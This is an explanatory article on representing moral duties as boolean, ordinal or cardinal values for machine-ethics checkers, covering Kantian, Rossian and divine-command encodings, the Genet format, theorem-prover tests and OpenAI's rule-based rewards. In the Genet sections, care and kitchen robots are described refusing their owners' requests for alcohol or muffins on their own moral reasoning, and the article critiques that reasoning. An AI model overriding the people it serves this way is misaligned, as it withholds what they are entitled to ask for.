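# Representing moral duties as true-or-false values or numbers for rule-checking algorithms

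## What a duty is and what a rule-checking program needs

In machine ethics, computer scientists and philosophers try to build machines that act ethically or judge the ethics of actions. One common method is to write moral rules into the program. A designer takes a duty, such as the duty to keep promises, turns it into a condition that a computer can test, and attaches a value to the result. The value may be true or false, a place in a ranking, or a number. A duty stored this way is an *encoded duty*. A *checker* is an algorithm that takes encoded duties and the available actions and returns a *verdict* on each action. The verdict is "forbidden", "permitted" or "required", or in some designs the action's place in a ranking.

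A common format is attractive because it lets a single checker run rules from quite different ethical theories. But the stored value may no longer express the duty it came from. To judge whether it does, we need some idea of what a duty is and what a computer may legitimately do with the value that represents it.

### Four kinds of deontology

Many of the rules that designers encode come from *deontology*, the family of ethical theories that require or forbid some acts whatever their overall consequences. Deontology is usually contrasted with utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the difference with a standard case called Transplant. Five patients will die unless each receives a transplant, and their surgeon could supply all the organs by killing one healthy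 patient. If nothing else is at stake, utilitarianism requires the surgeon to kill that patient. A deontologist can hold that the killing is wrong however many people it saves. On the most familiar deontological views, nobody may break a moral norm even to prevent others from committing more breaches of the same kind.

Immanuel Kant's version rests on the categorical imperative, a test for *maxims*. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, including the act, the circumstances and the purpose. One formulation of the imperative tells people to act only on maxims that they could will as a universal law. Another tells them never to treat a person merely as a means. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists four research projects that have modelled this imperative in software. The test is difficult to program because it applies to what the agent has in mind.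 *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of John, who means to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but tells her the truth because he is misinformed. A Kantian will judge that John acted wrongly, although Sally gets good directions.

According to divine command theory, an act is obligatory because God has commanded it. Someone who stays away from work on the Sabbath out of laziness makes the same physical movements as someone who rests because of the commandment, but on this theory only the second person acts rightly. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) lists divine commands as one source of rules a designer might use. Other sources include principles that people would accept under a suitable social contract and principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

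The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that no single principle lay behind all duties. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed several kinds of duty, without claiming that the list was complete or final. Fidelity to promises and reparation for wrongs rest on a person's own earlier acts. The others are gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not injuring others). Ross thought non-maleficence was more stringent than beneficence. Each is a *prima facie duty*, meaning one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. Ross gave no formula for the weighing. He thought that a person who studies the situation can form no more than a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing.

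A fourth kind starts from the person acted upon. On this view, rights are limits on what anyone may do to the holder, such as the right not to be used as a means to somebody else's ends. A different position, which the philosopher Robert Nozick labelled a "utilitarianism of rights", treats respect for rights as a good to be maximised. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this position is still consequentialist (it judges acts by the states of affairs they bring about), and it would allow someone to violate one person's rights to prevent two violations elsewhere. A right understood as a limit forbids this. The distinction matters for programmers because "minimise violations" and "do not violate" are both easy instructions to write but lead to different acts.

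Whichever kind a designer starts from, the program receives only the resulting rules. Bench-Capon acknowledges that the designer finds the rules and has the moral reasons for adopting them, while the program only follows them. He regards this as a thin version of deontology, but an adequate one for machines when people need to rely only on their behaviour.

Designers have worked this way for some time. Tolmeijer and colleagues sorted 49 papers by ethical theory, producing 50 entries because one paper describes two programs. Fifteen entries are purely deontological, and seven more combine deontology with consequentialism and rank one above the other. In total, 22 of the 50 therefore have a deontological element, or 24 if we include two hybrids that draw on deontology without ranking the theories. Nine entries are purely consequentialist. The sorting required judgement. Two philosophers and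 a computer scientist did it over several rounds and labelled eight entries "ambiguous".

These figures are now out of date. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics*, note that reviews of the work before 2020 tend to leave out systems built on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. Zhong and colleagues give no comparable count in their 2025 survey, which they describe as representative rather than exhaustive. They call consequentialism a popular choice among designers, perhaps the most popular, but find more variety among rule-based systems, which draw on Kant, Ross, the laws of war, traffic codes and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Because the two surveys selected their papers differently, comparing them cannot show whether deontology has become more or less popular.

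### The parts of an ordinary duty

Ross gives the example of a person who has promised to meet a friend at a particular time for some trivial purpose. On the way, the person gets a chance to prevent a serious accident or to help the victims of one. Ross thinks that breaking the appointment would then be justified.

| Part of the duty | In Ross's example |
|---|---|
| Who owes it | The person who made the promise |
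| To whom | The friend |
| To do what | Meet the friend |
| When | At the agreed time |
| With what exceptions | Preventing a serious accident, or helping its victims |
| For what reason | The promise itself |

The second row matters more morally than it might seem to, even though the first four rows all look like ordinary data. Ross writes that a promise gives someone else a moral claim on us. If the only duty were to produce as much good as possible, it would make no difference whether the good went to a friend we had made a promise to or to a stranger we had promised nothing. Ross thinks people are sure that it makes a great difference. If keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do exactly equal amounts of good, he would not hesitate to keep the promise.

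A designer can write exceptions into the duty, so that it reads "meet the friend unless there is an accident". Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that every further exception then means amending the rule, which can become extremely long. Bench-Capon thinks that foreseeing every exception is as impossible as foreseeing every consequence. He notes that laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" so that courts can decide based on the facts of each case.

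Ross leaves exceptions out of the definition of a duty. On his account, the duty to keep the promise still holds when the accident happens, but the duty to relieve distress is "more of a duty" in the circumstances. A designer who follows him does not need a long list of exceptions but must supply a way of comparing duties, which Ross left to judgement.

The last row, the reason, separates duties that would otherwise look identical. Handing a neighbour fifty pounds might keep a promise or make up for a broken window, and Ross saw no way to reduce one of these reasons to the other. He also distinguished the reason for a duty from the person's motive, holding that people have duties to do certain acts but not to have certain motives. Someone who keeps an appointment only for the free lunch has therefore still done what duty required. That separation is harder to make under Kant's test, which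 applies to maxims. How much a program would have to store therefore depends on the theory, but under either one a single true-or-false flag cannot record the reason.

### True-or-false values, ranks and amounts

Computers store the result of a moral test in one of a few formats, and each format permits different operations.

A *boolean value* is either true or false, and can record whether a statement such as "this act breaks the promise" is true. Logical operations are the appropriate ones for boolean values. A program can negate a value, or combine several with "and" and "or", as in "the act breaks the promise or it injures someone". Many programming languages treat true as 1 and false as 0, so a program can also add the values to count the duties an act breaks. Choosing the act with the lowest count assumes that all the duties matter equally, which the values themselves don't support.

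An *ordinal value* gives an item's place in an order. If a designer ranks a lie as 1, a theft as 2 and an injury as 3, with higher numbers worse, a program can conclude that the injury is worse than the theft and that the theft is worse than the lie. It can also pick out the worst item in a set. It cannot validly add the values, because the result depends on which labels the designer chose. Since 1 + 2 = 3, adding would suggest that a lie plus a theft is exactly as bad as an injury. The labels 1, 2 and 10 would express the same ranking, but 1 + 2 does not equal 10.

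With a *cardinal value*, the size of the gaps between values is also meaningful, so a program can compare differences and take averages weighted by probability. To add harms together, or treat one as ten times as bad as another, it also needs a meaningful zero, such as "no harm done". A *duty score*, a number for how far an act fulfils or violates a duty, is cardinal whenever a program uses it in such calculations. Treating duty scores as cardinal is a strong commitment. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, then ten injuries equal one death, which does not match most people's intuitions.

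One way to avoid such exchange rates is *lexical priority*, an ordering in which no amount of a lower-ranked value outweighs any amount of a higher-ranked one. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose each option has two values, written (a₁, a₂) for the first option and (b₁, b₂) for the second, and larger numbers are better. The first option wins if a₁ > b₁, or if a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂.

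*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sorts outcomes into ranked "utility classes". It borrows an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which someone chooses between an apple and a coin toss that may win a holiday in Hawaii. The holiday goes into the first class and the apple into the second, and each has a utility of 1 within its class. The program can add and subtract utilities within a class, but it can only rank outcomes from different classes, so even a thousand apples would not add up to the holiday.

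### What goes into a checker and what comes out

The same program gives a concrete picture of a checker's inputs. In their 2023 design, Kolker and colleagues describe a situation with a set of boolean variables. In the coin example there are three: whether the person has an apple, whether the person has gambled, and whether the person has won the holiday. All three start as false. The designer then supplies:

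- the available actions, here taking the apple and tossing the coin;
- for each action, the possible courses of events, where an event changes one variable and has a probability;
- the utility classes, for theories that assess outcomes;
- the forbidden states, for theories that prohibit things. A rule against gambling, for example, becomes the instruction that the variable "has gambled" must not be true.

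Much of the ethical work happens before the checker starts. Kolker and colleagues assume that somebody has already translated general rules into rules about these particular variables and worked out what might follow from each action.

Systems also differ in what they output. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe systems that return a binary judgement (acceptable or not acceptable), systems that place an act on a scale from very ethical to very unethical, and systems that choose an action. Some of the last group pass their choice to a person, and others carry it out themselves. Most of the papers in their survey deal with choosing or carrying out actions, and about 15 per cent deal only with judgement.

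A checker that serves several ethical theories is harder to design when those theories produce different kinds of output. Kolker and colleagues mention an earlier system by Ecoffet and Lehman in which ethical theories vote on what to do. Its designers struggled to compare utilitarian theories, which score each action, with deontological ones, which tend to return only "permissible" or "impermissible". A common format is meant to make the outputs comparable.

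Designers want a checker that handles several moral theories because they cannot settle which theory is right. Philosophers disagree, as do the people affected, and a programmer has no special authority to decide for them. Kolker and colleagues (2025) would leave the choice of theories to the stakeholders who must approve a system before its release (owners, regulators, or the people it affects), and they expect those stakeholders to approve conflicting theories. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that moral opinion differs between cultures and that a single country can split roughly in half over abortion or euthanasia. They also caution against exaggerating the problem, because experts and the public largely agree on how to behave in everyday situations. The case for such a checker is therefore strongest for machines that will face contested choices.

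### The case of the lost insulin

One such choice is simple enough to follow through every stage of encoding. The dilemma comes from a discussion by Coleman, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon adapted for machine ethics. The version with probabilities is in the 2025 paper by Kolker and colleagues.

Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs more to stay alive. His neighbour Carla has insulin in her house, but Hal has no permission to go in and take it. His duty has the same parts as the promise. He owes it to Carla, it requires him to leave her insulin alone unless she agrees to his taking it, and the reason for it is that the insulin belongs to her. The dispute is over whether the danger to his life counts as an exception.

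Hal's regular delivery will arrive in two hours. If he waits, he dies with probability 0.6 in the first hour. If he survives it he faces the same choice again, and waiting through the second hour carries the same risk of 0.6. If he takes Carla's insulin, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome if Hal takes the insulin | Probability |
|---|---|
| Carla does not need it, and both live | 0.6 |
| The insulin is not enough, and only Hal dies | 0.15 |
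| Carla needed it, and only Carla dies | 0.15 |
| Both die | 0.1 |

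## Writing an ethical theory down as a list of duties

Before a checker can return a verdict on Hal, it needs a duty that applies to him. A designer can either write the duties down in advance, such as "do not steal" and "do not kill", or program the test that generates an ethical theory's duties and have the program determine whether taking the insulin passes.

Listing duties works well for a theory that already comes as a list, such as a divine command theory that takes its duties from the Ten Commandments. Kant's ethics is harder to list. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) points out that Kant thought nobody could draw up a complete list of duties and that people should repeat the reasoning for each moral decision. The paper's file format still requires his theory to be written as a list.

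### The Genet format

Rautenbach and Keet, two computer scientists, wanted machines to be able to switch between ethical theories. In their example, a kitchen robot's obese owner asks for another batch of muffins. The robot bakes them if it follows egoism on the owner's behalf, but refuses if it follows utilitarianism, because of the cost of health care. They also wanted a compact format, since storing every moral opinion of everyone a machine might affect could take gigabytes per person. Their format, Genet (from "general ethical theory"), stores a theory in a few kilobytes of XML, a standard text format for structured data.

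Each Genet file belongs to one person, family or business and starts from a standard theory, so a file might hold "Mia's Kantianism". Apart from these names, it has five parts:

- `consequentiality` is a boolean. It is true for utilitarianism and egoism, and false for Kantianism and divine command theory.
- `agent` is the person or organisation on whose behalf the machine reasons. Rautenbach and Keet do not allow the machine itself to be the agent.
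- `patientKinds` lists the beings that count morally: humans, other animals, nature or other sentient beings. A file must include at least one kind, because an empty list would mean that nothing matters.
- `influenceThresholds` holds two percentages for how seriously to take requests from people who are under the influence of a substance or of an outside event such as a bereavement. At 100 per cent, a request keeps its full weight whatever state the person is in.
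- `principles` contains one or more entries. Each has a good-or-bad flag, a subject (the agent, the patients or all of them) and a short text label.

Here are two of the files that Rautenbach and Keet print, one for a train company that follows divine commands and one for a Kantian called Mia:

| Field | Divine command file | Kantian file |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist? | false | false |
| Who counts | humans, other animals, nature | humans |
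| Thresholds | external 0%, substance 50% | external 0%, substance 50% |
| Principles | `blasphemy`, false; `respectParents`, true; `kill`, false; `adultery`, false; `theft`, false; `lie`, false | `universallyWillable`, true; `mereMeans`, false |
| Subject of the principles | patients | all |

The first file is a recognisable summary of the commandments. Rautenbach and Keet merged the first four into `blasphemy` and dropped the last one because it prohibits a desire rather than an act. They explain that the ban on killing should protect the agent as well as everyone else, but in the printed file it covers only patients. Anyone who knows the commandments can spot and correct a mistake like that.

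A checker with this file could judge Hal's case quickly if someone had already decided that taking the insulin counts as theft. The danger to his life would make no difference, because Genet's principles have no exceptions. Rautenbach and Keet worry that an exception for saving a life would lead to another for preventing serious harm, and then to others, until the principle was useless. When two principles conflict, as when a murderer asks a man where his mother is, the machine reports the conflict to its user and makes no decision.

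Unlike `kill`, which names a kind of act, the Kantian file's label `universallyWillable` names the result of a procedure. To find out whether the label applies, someone has to state the agent's maxim, imagine everybody acting on it, and check whether that world is coherent. The file has no field for the maxim, its circumstances or its purpose, and no instructions for imagining the world. It also gives no test for distinguishing using a person merely as a means from the ordinary way passengers use a bus driver.

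Rautenbach and Keet would not call this a defect, because they describe Genet as a static definition and leave the reasoning to whoever designs the machine. Software normally keeps data and reasoning separate, and this suits the commandments, since most of their content is in the data. But nearly all of Kant's theory is left to the reasoning component, so two machines could load the same Kantian file and reach opposite verdicts, and nothing in the file would show which one had misinterpreted Kant.

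### Mia and the care robot

A case that Rautenbach and Keet take from the philosopher Jason Millar shows how much the missing reasoning matters. Mia, an alcoholic, has a care robot because she cannot care for herself after an injury. One day she gets very drunk and asks the robot for more alcohol. The robot, which reasons on her behalf, can serve the drink or decline.

If Mia is an egoist, the robot declines to serve her the drink. Rautenbach and Keet suppose that she is 85 per cent drunk and that her file sets the threshold for substances at 30 per cent, so her request doesn't count. Serving her would still do some good, because people like to have their wishes followed, but it is optional, and the robot declines because the drink would harm her body. If she follows the commandments, the robot may serve or decline, since none of them mentions drunkenness. If she is a Kantian, the robot serves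 the drink.

In the Kantian argument, Rautenbach and Keet test the act of declining. Under `universallyWillable`, they consider a world in which robots always obey their masters, find it coherent, and conclude that declining passes. They appear to have tested the wrong world, because a robot that declines is disobeying. The relevant world is one in which care robots always refuse drunk patients. Declining might pass there too if the refusals still protected patients' health, but it might fail if patients began to keep a private supply and the refusals no longer protected anyone.

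The mix-up does not affect the verdict, which rests on `mereMeans`. Rautenbach and Keet argue that a robot that declines puts its own goal of healing Mia above her goal, and so treats her as a mere means. But healing Mia is for her benefit, and if overriding her wishes for her own good counts as using her, then so does nearly every protective refusal. The argument also relies on the robot's goals, although the agent in the file is Mia and the format does not allow the robot to be one. They also ignore the 50 per cent threshold in her Kantian file. If Mia is as drunk as in the egoist version, her request should carry no weight here either.

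Rautenbach and Keet evaluated Genet by building arguments like this one by hand for three cases and four theories. They found that different theories led to different actions, which they take as a reason to give machines more than one theory. This is some evidence that the choice of file matters, but much weaker evidence that a file represents its theory correctly, because in the Kantian case they had to supply almost every step of the argument themselves.

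### Powers and the consistency test

Programming the test itself means supplying those steps in code. In an early discussion, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Powers suggests that a machine could sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking whether the maxim behind each act is consistent.

In one of Kant's examples, someone short of cash plans to get a loan by falsely promising to repay it. The program turns this maxim into a rule that everyone short of cash makes false promises to repay, then looks for a contradiction between the rule and the original plan. The two are consistent on their own, because the person is doing what the rule says everyone in that position does. A contradiction appears only if the program also includes the fact that lenders stop believing promises that are always false.

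Powers warned that a bare consistency test might be vacuous because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, and he considered adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. The user must therefore supply the background rules as well as the maxim.

He also thought that the reasoning might be *non-monotonic*, meaning that new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. In standard logic, an extra premise never does this. In the loan example, the contradiction would disappear if it turned out that lenders rely on collateral and ignore promises. The following year, Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, distinguished three ways of understanding the test: straightforward deduction from facts, commonsense reasoning with a non-monotonic logic, and a check for coherence similar to the way people revise their beliefs. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020)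 describes a non-monotonic version of Kant's imperative written in answer set programming, which lets a program withdraw conclusions.

### Generalising the agent's reasons

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, assign the background facts to a separate part of the system. The ethical principle produces a factual statement, which they call a test proposition, and observation determines whether it is true. They separate the two because a machine that learns its ethics from people's behaviour would be inferring what people ought to do from what they do.

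Their version of Kant's test applies to an *action plan*, which consists of an act and the agent's reasons for it. Write C(a) for "the reasons apply to agent a" and A(a) for "a does the act". The plan passes only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The arrow ⇒ₓ means that person x regards the reasons as justifying the act. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The agent must therefore be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's reasons still applied and the agent still did the act.

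The main example is a theft. Someone steals a watch on open display in a shop for two reasons: the thief would like to have an item on display, and can get away with stealing it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security measures and the thief could no longer get away with it. The second reason would then be false, so the plan fails and the theft is unethical.

Kim and colleagues treat a driver's use of an ambulance siren in the same way. Suppose the driver's only reason for using it is to arrive sooner. If all ambulances used their sirens on every trip, other drivers might begin to ignore them, and the siren would no longer save any time.

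For each plan, the user has to state the agent's reasons and find evidence for the test proposition. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft, and they expect machine learning to help with such questions. The owners would be predicting their response to a situation none of them has faced, so their answers would be less reliable than ordinary observations. To be ethical, a plan that passes the test must also meet Kim and colleagues' separate requirements to maximise utility and respect other people's autonomy.

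They believe a program could generate the test propositions fairly easily, but they leave engineering questions aside and work through their examples by hand. They use logical notation to make the principle precise but do not define rules of deduction for it. A programmer would have to provide those rules before a computer could run the test.

### Proving that a maxim defeats itself

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) presents a working program that runs in Isabelle, a theorem prover (software that searches for proofs and checks them). Singh took an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle and added about 100 lines of code, including Kant's formula of universal law as an axiom. Each maxim in the program has the usual three parts: circumstances, act and goal.

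Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in looking for a *practical contradiction*. A maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on the maxim. The alternative is to look for a *logical contradiction*, where the act itself becomes impossible. This can rule out false promises, since the practice of promising might not exist if everyone made them, but not killing, which would still be possible if everyone did it.

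The program can distinguish a lie from a joke. Singh defines both as knowingly saying something false, but only a lie's goal requires someone to believe the falsehood. Singh also assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. Isabelle can then prove that lying is prohibited, because universal lying defeats the liar's goal, and that joking is permissible. The proofs are sound given their premises, but most of the difference between lying and joking is already in the definitions.

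Of these Kantian projects, Singh's has the most systematic evaluation. Singh wrote down properties that a Kantian theory ought to have and used Isabelle to search for a proof of or counterexample to each one. Singh reports that the program did better on these tests than two other formalisations. The tests measure how well the program agrees with Kantian scholarship, but not how it would handle a case that nobody had prepared for it.

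The work also revealed a problem that Singh had not found in the philosophical literature. The axiom produced inconsistencies when applied to maxims whose circumstances already included the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", so Singh had to exclude these maxims.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, also looks for practical contradictions but in a new logic, called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. A maxim here is an act and a purpose, without circumstances. The test has three steps: the agent wills that everyone act on the maxim, the agent wills the maxim itself, and the reasoner checks whether the two lead to a contradiction. Olson's first example is Karli, who makes a false promise to repay her friend Jan in order to get money for travel. The user supplies three facts:

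- Somebody else also wants travel money.
- A promise to repay gets a person this money only if the other party believes it.
- People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The logic replaces the names with variables, which turns Karli's maxim into the law that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Karli wills this law. Since somebody else wants travel money, that person makes a false promise.
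2. It follows that nobody believes promises to repay.
3. Karli's own false promise therefore cannot get her the money.
4. By willing her maxim, Karli is also committed to the view that her false promise does get her the money.
5. Karli has willed a contradiction, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

The proof needs the third fact to connect false promises with disbelief. Without it, there is no contradiction and the false promise becomes permissible. But the fact is too strong, because it makes a single false promise enough for everyone to stop believing. Karli's maxim already includes one false promise, her own, so the contradiction follows from her maxim alone, even if nobody else acts on it. Since the proof never needs the universal law, it can hardly be an application of Kant's test. Olson recognises the underlying problem, noting that promising survives occasional breaches and that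 "all" and "some" cannot express this. Future versions are to include words such as "most" and "few", which should allow a more realistic third fact.

Olson's other two examples are murdering a rival for a job and refusing to ever help anyone, so as to have more leisure. The murderer's plan fails because, in a world where candidates kill their rivals, a rival would kill the murderer too. In the example about refusing to help, the user supplies the facts that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without some help. Willing anything requires being alive, so a person who wills a world without help wills a contradiction.

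Olson derives from this result a duty to help somebody at some point. The derivation defines doing an act for a purpose as obligatory if leaving it undone for the same purpose is impermissible. Leisure was the purpose of not helping, so the resulting formula literally means that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure*. Olson reads it simply as a duty to help. But the logic is meant for assessing purposes as well as acts, and Kant did not have in mind a duty to help others for the sake of one's own free time.

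Olson proves all three results by hand, and automating such tests may be impractical. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, analysed the computing time and memory that ethical theories demand and found that most of the problems they pose are intractable, which roughly means that the work grows exponentially or faster with the size of the problem. Olson's test is also difficult to automate because a maxim is permissible only if no contradiction follows from it, and no algorithm can establish that in every case in a logic this expressive.

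Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by testing rules before they build the machine. Kim and colleagues note that the test propositions need not appear in the finished system. The machine would then contain only the rules that passed. This is again a list of duties, but each duty has a derivation.

### Who describes the maxim?

All these tests start from a maxim that somebody has already worded, and the wording can decide the result. Philosophers call this the *tailoring objection*. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". This maxim passes because so few people are called John Doe that lies would still work if all of them acted on it, and Singh's program has no means of rejecting it. Singh acknowledges that the program would need a definition of relevance to dismiss a person's name as morally irrelevant, and leaves this to future work.

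The same thing happens with Hal, because two maxims that both describe what he does get different results. One is "when I will probably die without insulin and have lost mine through no fault of my own, I will take my neighbour's in order to live". Emergencies like this are rare, so neighbours would probably go on keeping insulin where he could reach it, and the maxim passes. The other is "when I badly need something that my neighbour has, I will take it". If everyone acted on it, people would start locking their things away, so it fails.

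*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) gives the most developed reply. It requires an action plan to be *maximal*, meaning as general as it can be while still describing the agent's actual reasoning. For example, an ambulance driver uses the siren when there is no emergency, because heavy traffic would make him late for an appointment with his boss. The plan passes if it is written as a rule about appointments with the boss. Such appointments rarely coincide with heavy traffic, so the city would have no reason to crack down even if every driver followed the rule.

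Hooker and Kim then ask what the driver would do if he were late to pick up his children from day care. If he would use the siren then too, or has no particular reason to treat the two cases differently, the boss was never part of his reasoning. His actual plan is to use the siren whenever it is very important to be on time, he would otherwise be late, and he can get away with it. If all ambulance drivers did that, the city would monitor them closely and they could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. Once C is the agent's genuine set of reasons, no stricter set that implies C can replace it. Kim and colleagues impose a similar condition on the thief, whose reasons must refer to an item in a shop rather than a watch, because the fact that it is a watch makes no difference to the thief's justification.

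This is a good answer to people who disguise their reasons, but it works less well for someone whose reasons really are narrow and strange. If a man sincerely treats being called John Doe as part of his justification for lying, the narrow maxim accurately describes his reasoning and passes. To exclude it, we would have to make the moral judgement that names are a bad kind of reason.

The requirement is also hard to apply to a machine, which has no reasons apart from its program. Hooker and Kim treat the human programmer as the agent and accept that people must identify the maximal plans. They say this requires human judgement only about facts. The driver's likely actions on the way to day care are a factual question, but a programmer who wants a rule approved has an incentive to describe it in whatever way will get it approved, and nobody else can easily check the programmer's reasons.

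Olson tries to prevent tailoring by leaving circumstances out of maxims. This blocks the John Doe maxim in its original form, but a user can put the same detail into the description of the act. Olson admits that descriptions of acts also cause trouble. If the input truthfully describes Karli's murder of Jan as "destroys a collection of cells", the test may permit it. Olson concludes that the logic reduces how much moral intuition people have to encode but may not eliminate the need for it.

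Changing the description is sometimes legitimate. Kant's critics have long objected that his test forbids lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Korsgaard replies that the murderer is hiding his intentions, so the maxim is really to lie to a liar. Singh's program proves that this maxim is permissible, given further assumptions about what people believe. Korsgaard's redescription picks out something that seems to matter morally, unlike the reference to John Doe. She accepts that it fails if the murderer openly announces his plan, and thinks the right response then is to refuse to answer.

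Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, proposes having the machine describe the situation. Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems lack practical judgement but argues that transformer models, the kind of neural network behind current language models, have a mechanism that serves the same function and could form maxims that take the morally important facts into account. Such a model might well describe Hal's situation sensibly, since its training text contains many human descriptions of emergencies and thefts. But it would have learned which facts are important from how people write about them, and Kim and colleagues designed their system to keep that kind of learning out of moral questions.

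## Deciding whether a duty is broken in a given case

A rule against stealing doesn't apply to what Hal does until someone or something classifies it as stealing. He takes Carla's insulin without her permission, which sounds like theft. But his own delivery will arrive in two hours and he could then replace what he took, so calling it borrowing in an emergency would not be obviously wrong. A checker cannot settle this, because it starts from a value for "this act is theft" and works out what follows.

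Designers have three main ways to determine whether an act breaks a duty. They can define the situation's variables by hand, ask people to label cases, or have a language model compare a description of the act with a written rule.

### Setting the variables by hand

Deciding whether a duty is broken takes more work for some rules than for others. Zhong and colleagues separate general rules, such as Kant's imperative, from rules for a particular domain, such as the Highway Code. A speed limit refers to something a car can measure, but "respect people's privacy" does not, so the designer must decide which facts in the domain count as a breach.

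Kolker and colleagues do this for an automated university library. A student who has left revision until the night before a test searches for something to read, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending it would help the student but would use the others' borrowing records. Four boolean variables record whether the system has compromised students' data, whether the student uses the book, whether the student passes, and whether the other students find out. Recommending the book always makes the first variable true, which the duty forbids, so the recommendation breaks the duty in every possible course of events.

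Kolker and colleagues offer two possible grounds for the prohibition: British data protection law, which restricts the use of personal data to specified purposes, and the doctrine of double effect, which forbids bringing about a good result by means of a bad one. Both are open to argument. If the library had told students on joining that it would use their loans to make recommendations, a designer could reasonably set the variable to false, and the duty would then forbid nothing. The program cannot assess these arguments because it receives only the variable's value.

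The main advantage of hand-set variables is that people can inspect them, so a critic of the library example can point to the exact value that should change. But a designer has to set the variables again for every new kind of situation, and the machine has no value to use in situations the designer didn't foresee.

### Labels from experts and the public

Designers can also collect cases that people have already judged and have the program generalise from them. Of the examples Zhong and colleagues list, three projects take their cases from experts and nine survey the general public. Experts sometimes give scores instead of labels, as in some medical systems.

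People can agree closely when the criterion is specific. To validate *ProfBench* (2025), a set of criteria for grading professional work, additional annotators with the same expertise rechecked 1,127 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion. Their agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But those criteria concern the content of technical answers, and moral labels are harder to define. For *NormBank* (2023), American annotators described situations in which a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. "Expected" includes both what duty requires and what people will very probably do anyway, and "unexpected" includes both forbidden and merely rare behaviour. These labels suit a description of social life, but a checker that treated "unexpected" as "forbidden" would prohibit behaviour that is unusual but harmless.

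The annotation instructions for *NoRA* (2026), a benchmark of scenes filmed from a first-person viewpoint, separate facts from evaluation. Annotators first list five to ten facts about a scene, avoiding words such as "rude" or "irresponsible" where they could state the visible evidence instead. They then link the facts to reasons for action, such as safety, privacy or politeness, and list missing facts that could change the decision. In Hal's case, the facts would include that the insulin belongs to Carla, that she has not agreed to let him take it, and that he will probably die without it. The list of facts could not say that he "steals" it. Whether Carla needs the insulin herself would be a missing fact. Separating the steps makes it easier to see where annotators make moral judgements, although they already need some moral judgement to choose which facts to list.

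### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A language model can read a description of a case that nobody has labelled and compare it with a rule in ordinary words. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI used this to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. The acts under judgement are the chatbot's replies, and the method has four steps:

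1. People write a policy that sets out which requests the chatbot should refuse and what a good refusal looks like.
2. Researchers break the policy into propositions that are true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language".
3. A second language model, the grader, answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1.
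4. A formula weights these numbers and adds them to the chatbot's ordinary reward for being helpful.

If φᵢ is the number for proposition i and wᵢ is its weight, the formula is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Suppose judgmental language has a weight of −3, and two refusals differ only in tone. If the grader assigns a 0.1 probability of judgmental language to the polite one and 0.9 to the scolding one, they lose 0.3 and 2.7 points respectively. In the main experiments, a fitting procedure chooses the weights using pairs of sample replies ranked according to the policy. Each pair adds a penalty of max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better), which is zero when the better reply's R is at least one point higher. The formula also uses probabilities for broader classes of reply, such as "ideal", which the program calculates from the propositions.

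Mu and colleagues split the policy up because they had observed that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they apply a long policy. They tested graders of different sizes on 518 replies labelled by hand. The largest grader was right 93.6 per cent of the time on average, and the next largest 74.8 per cent. The largest grader's accuracy ranged from 82.9 per cent on whether a reply fully complied with the request to 99.6 per cent on whether it contained threats. The score for threats is less impressive than it looks, because two much smaller graders scored nearly 98 per cent, which a grader could do by always answering "no" if threats were rare. Mu and colleagues also used the labelled replies to tune the grader's instructions, so accuracy on new replies could be lower.

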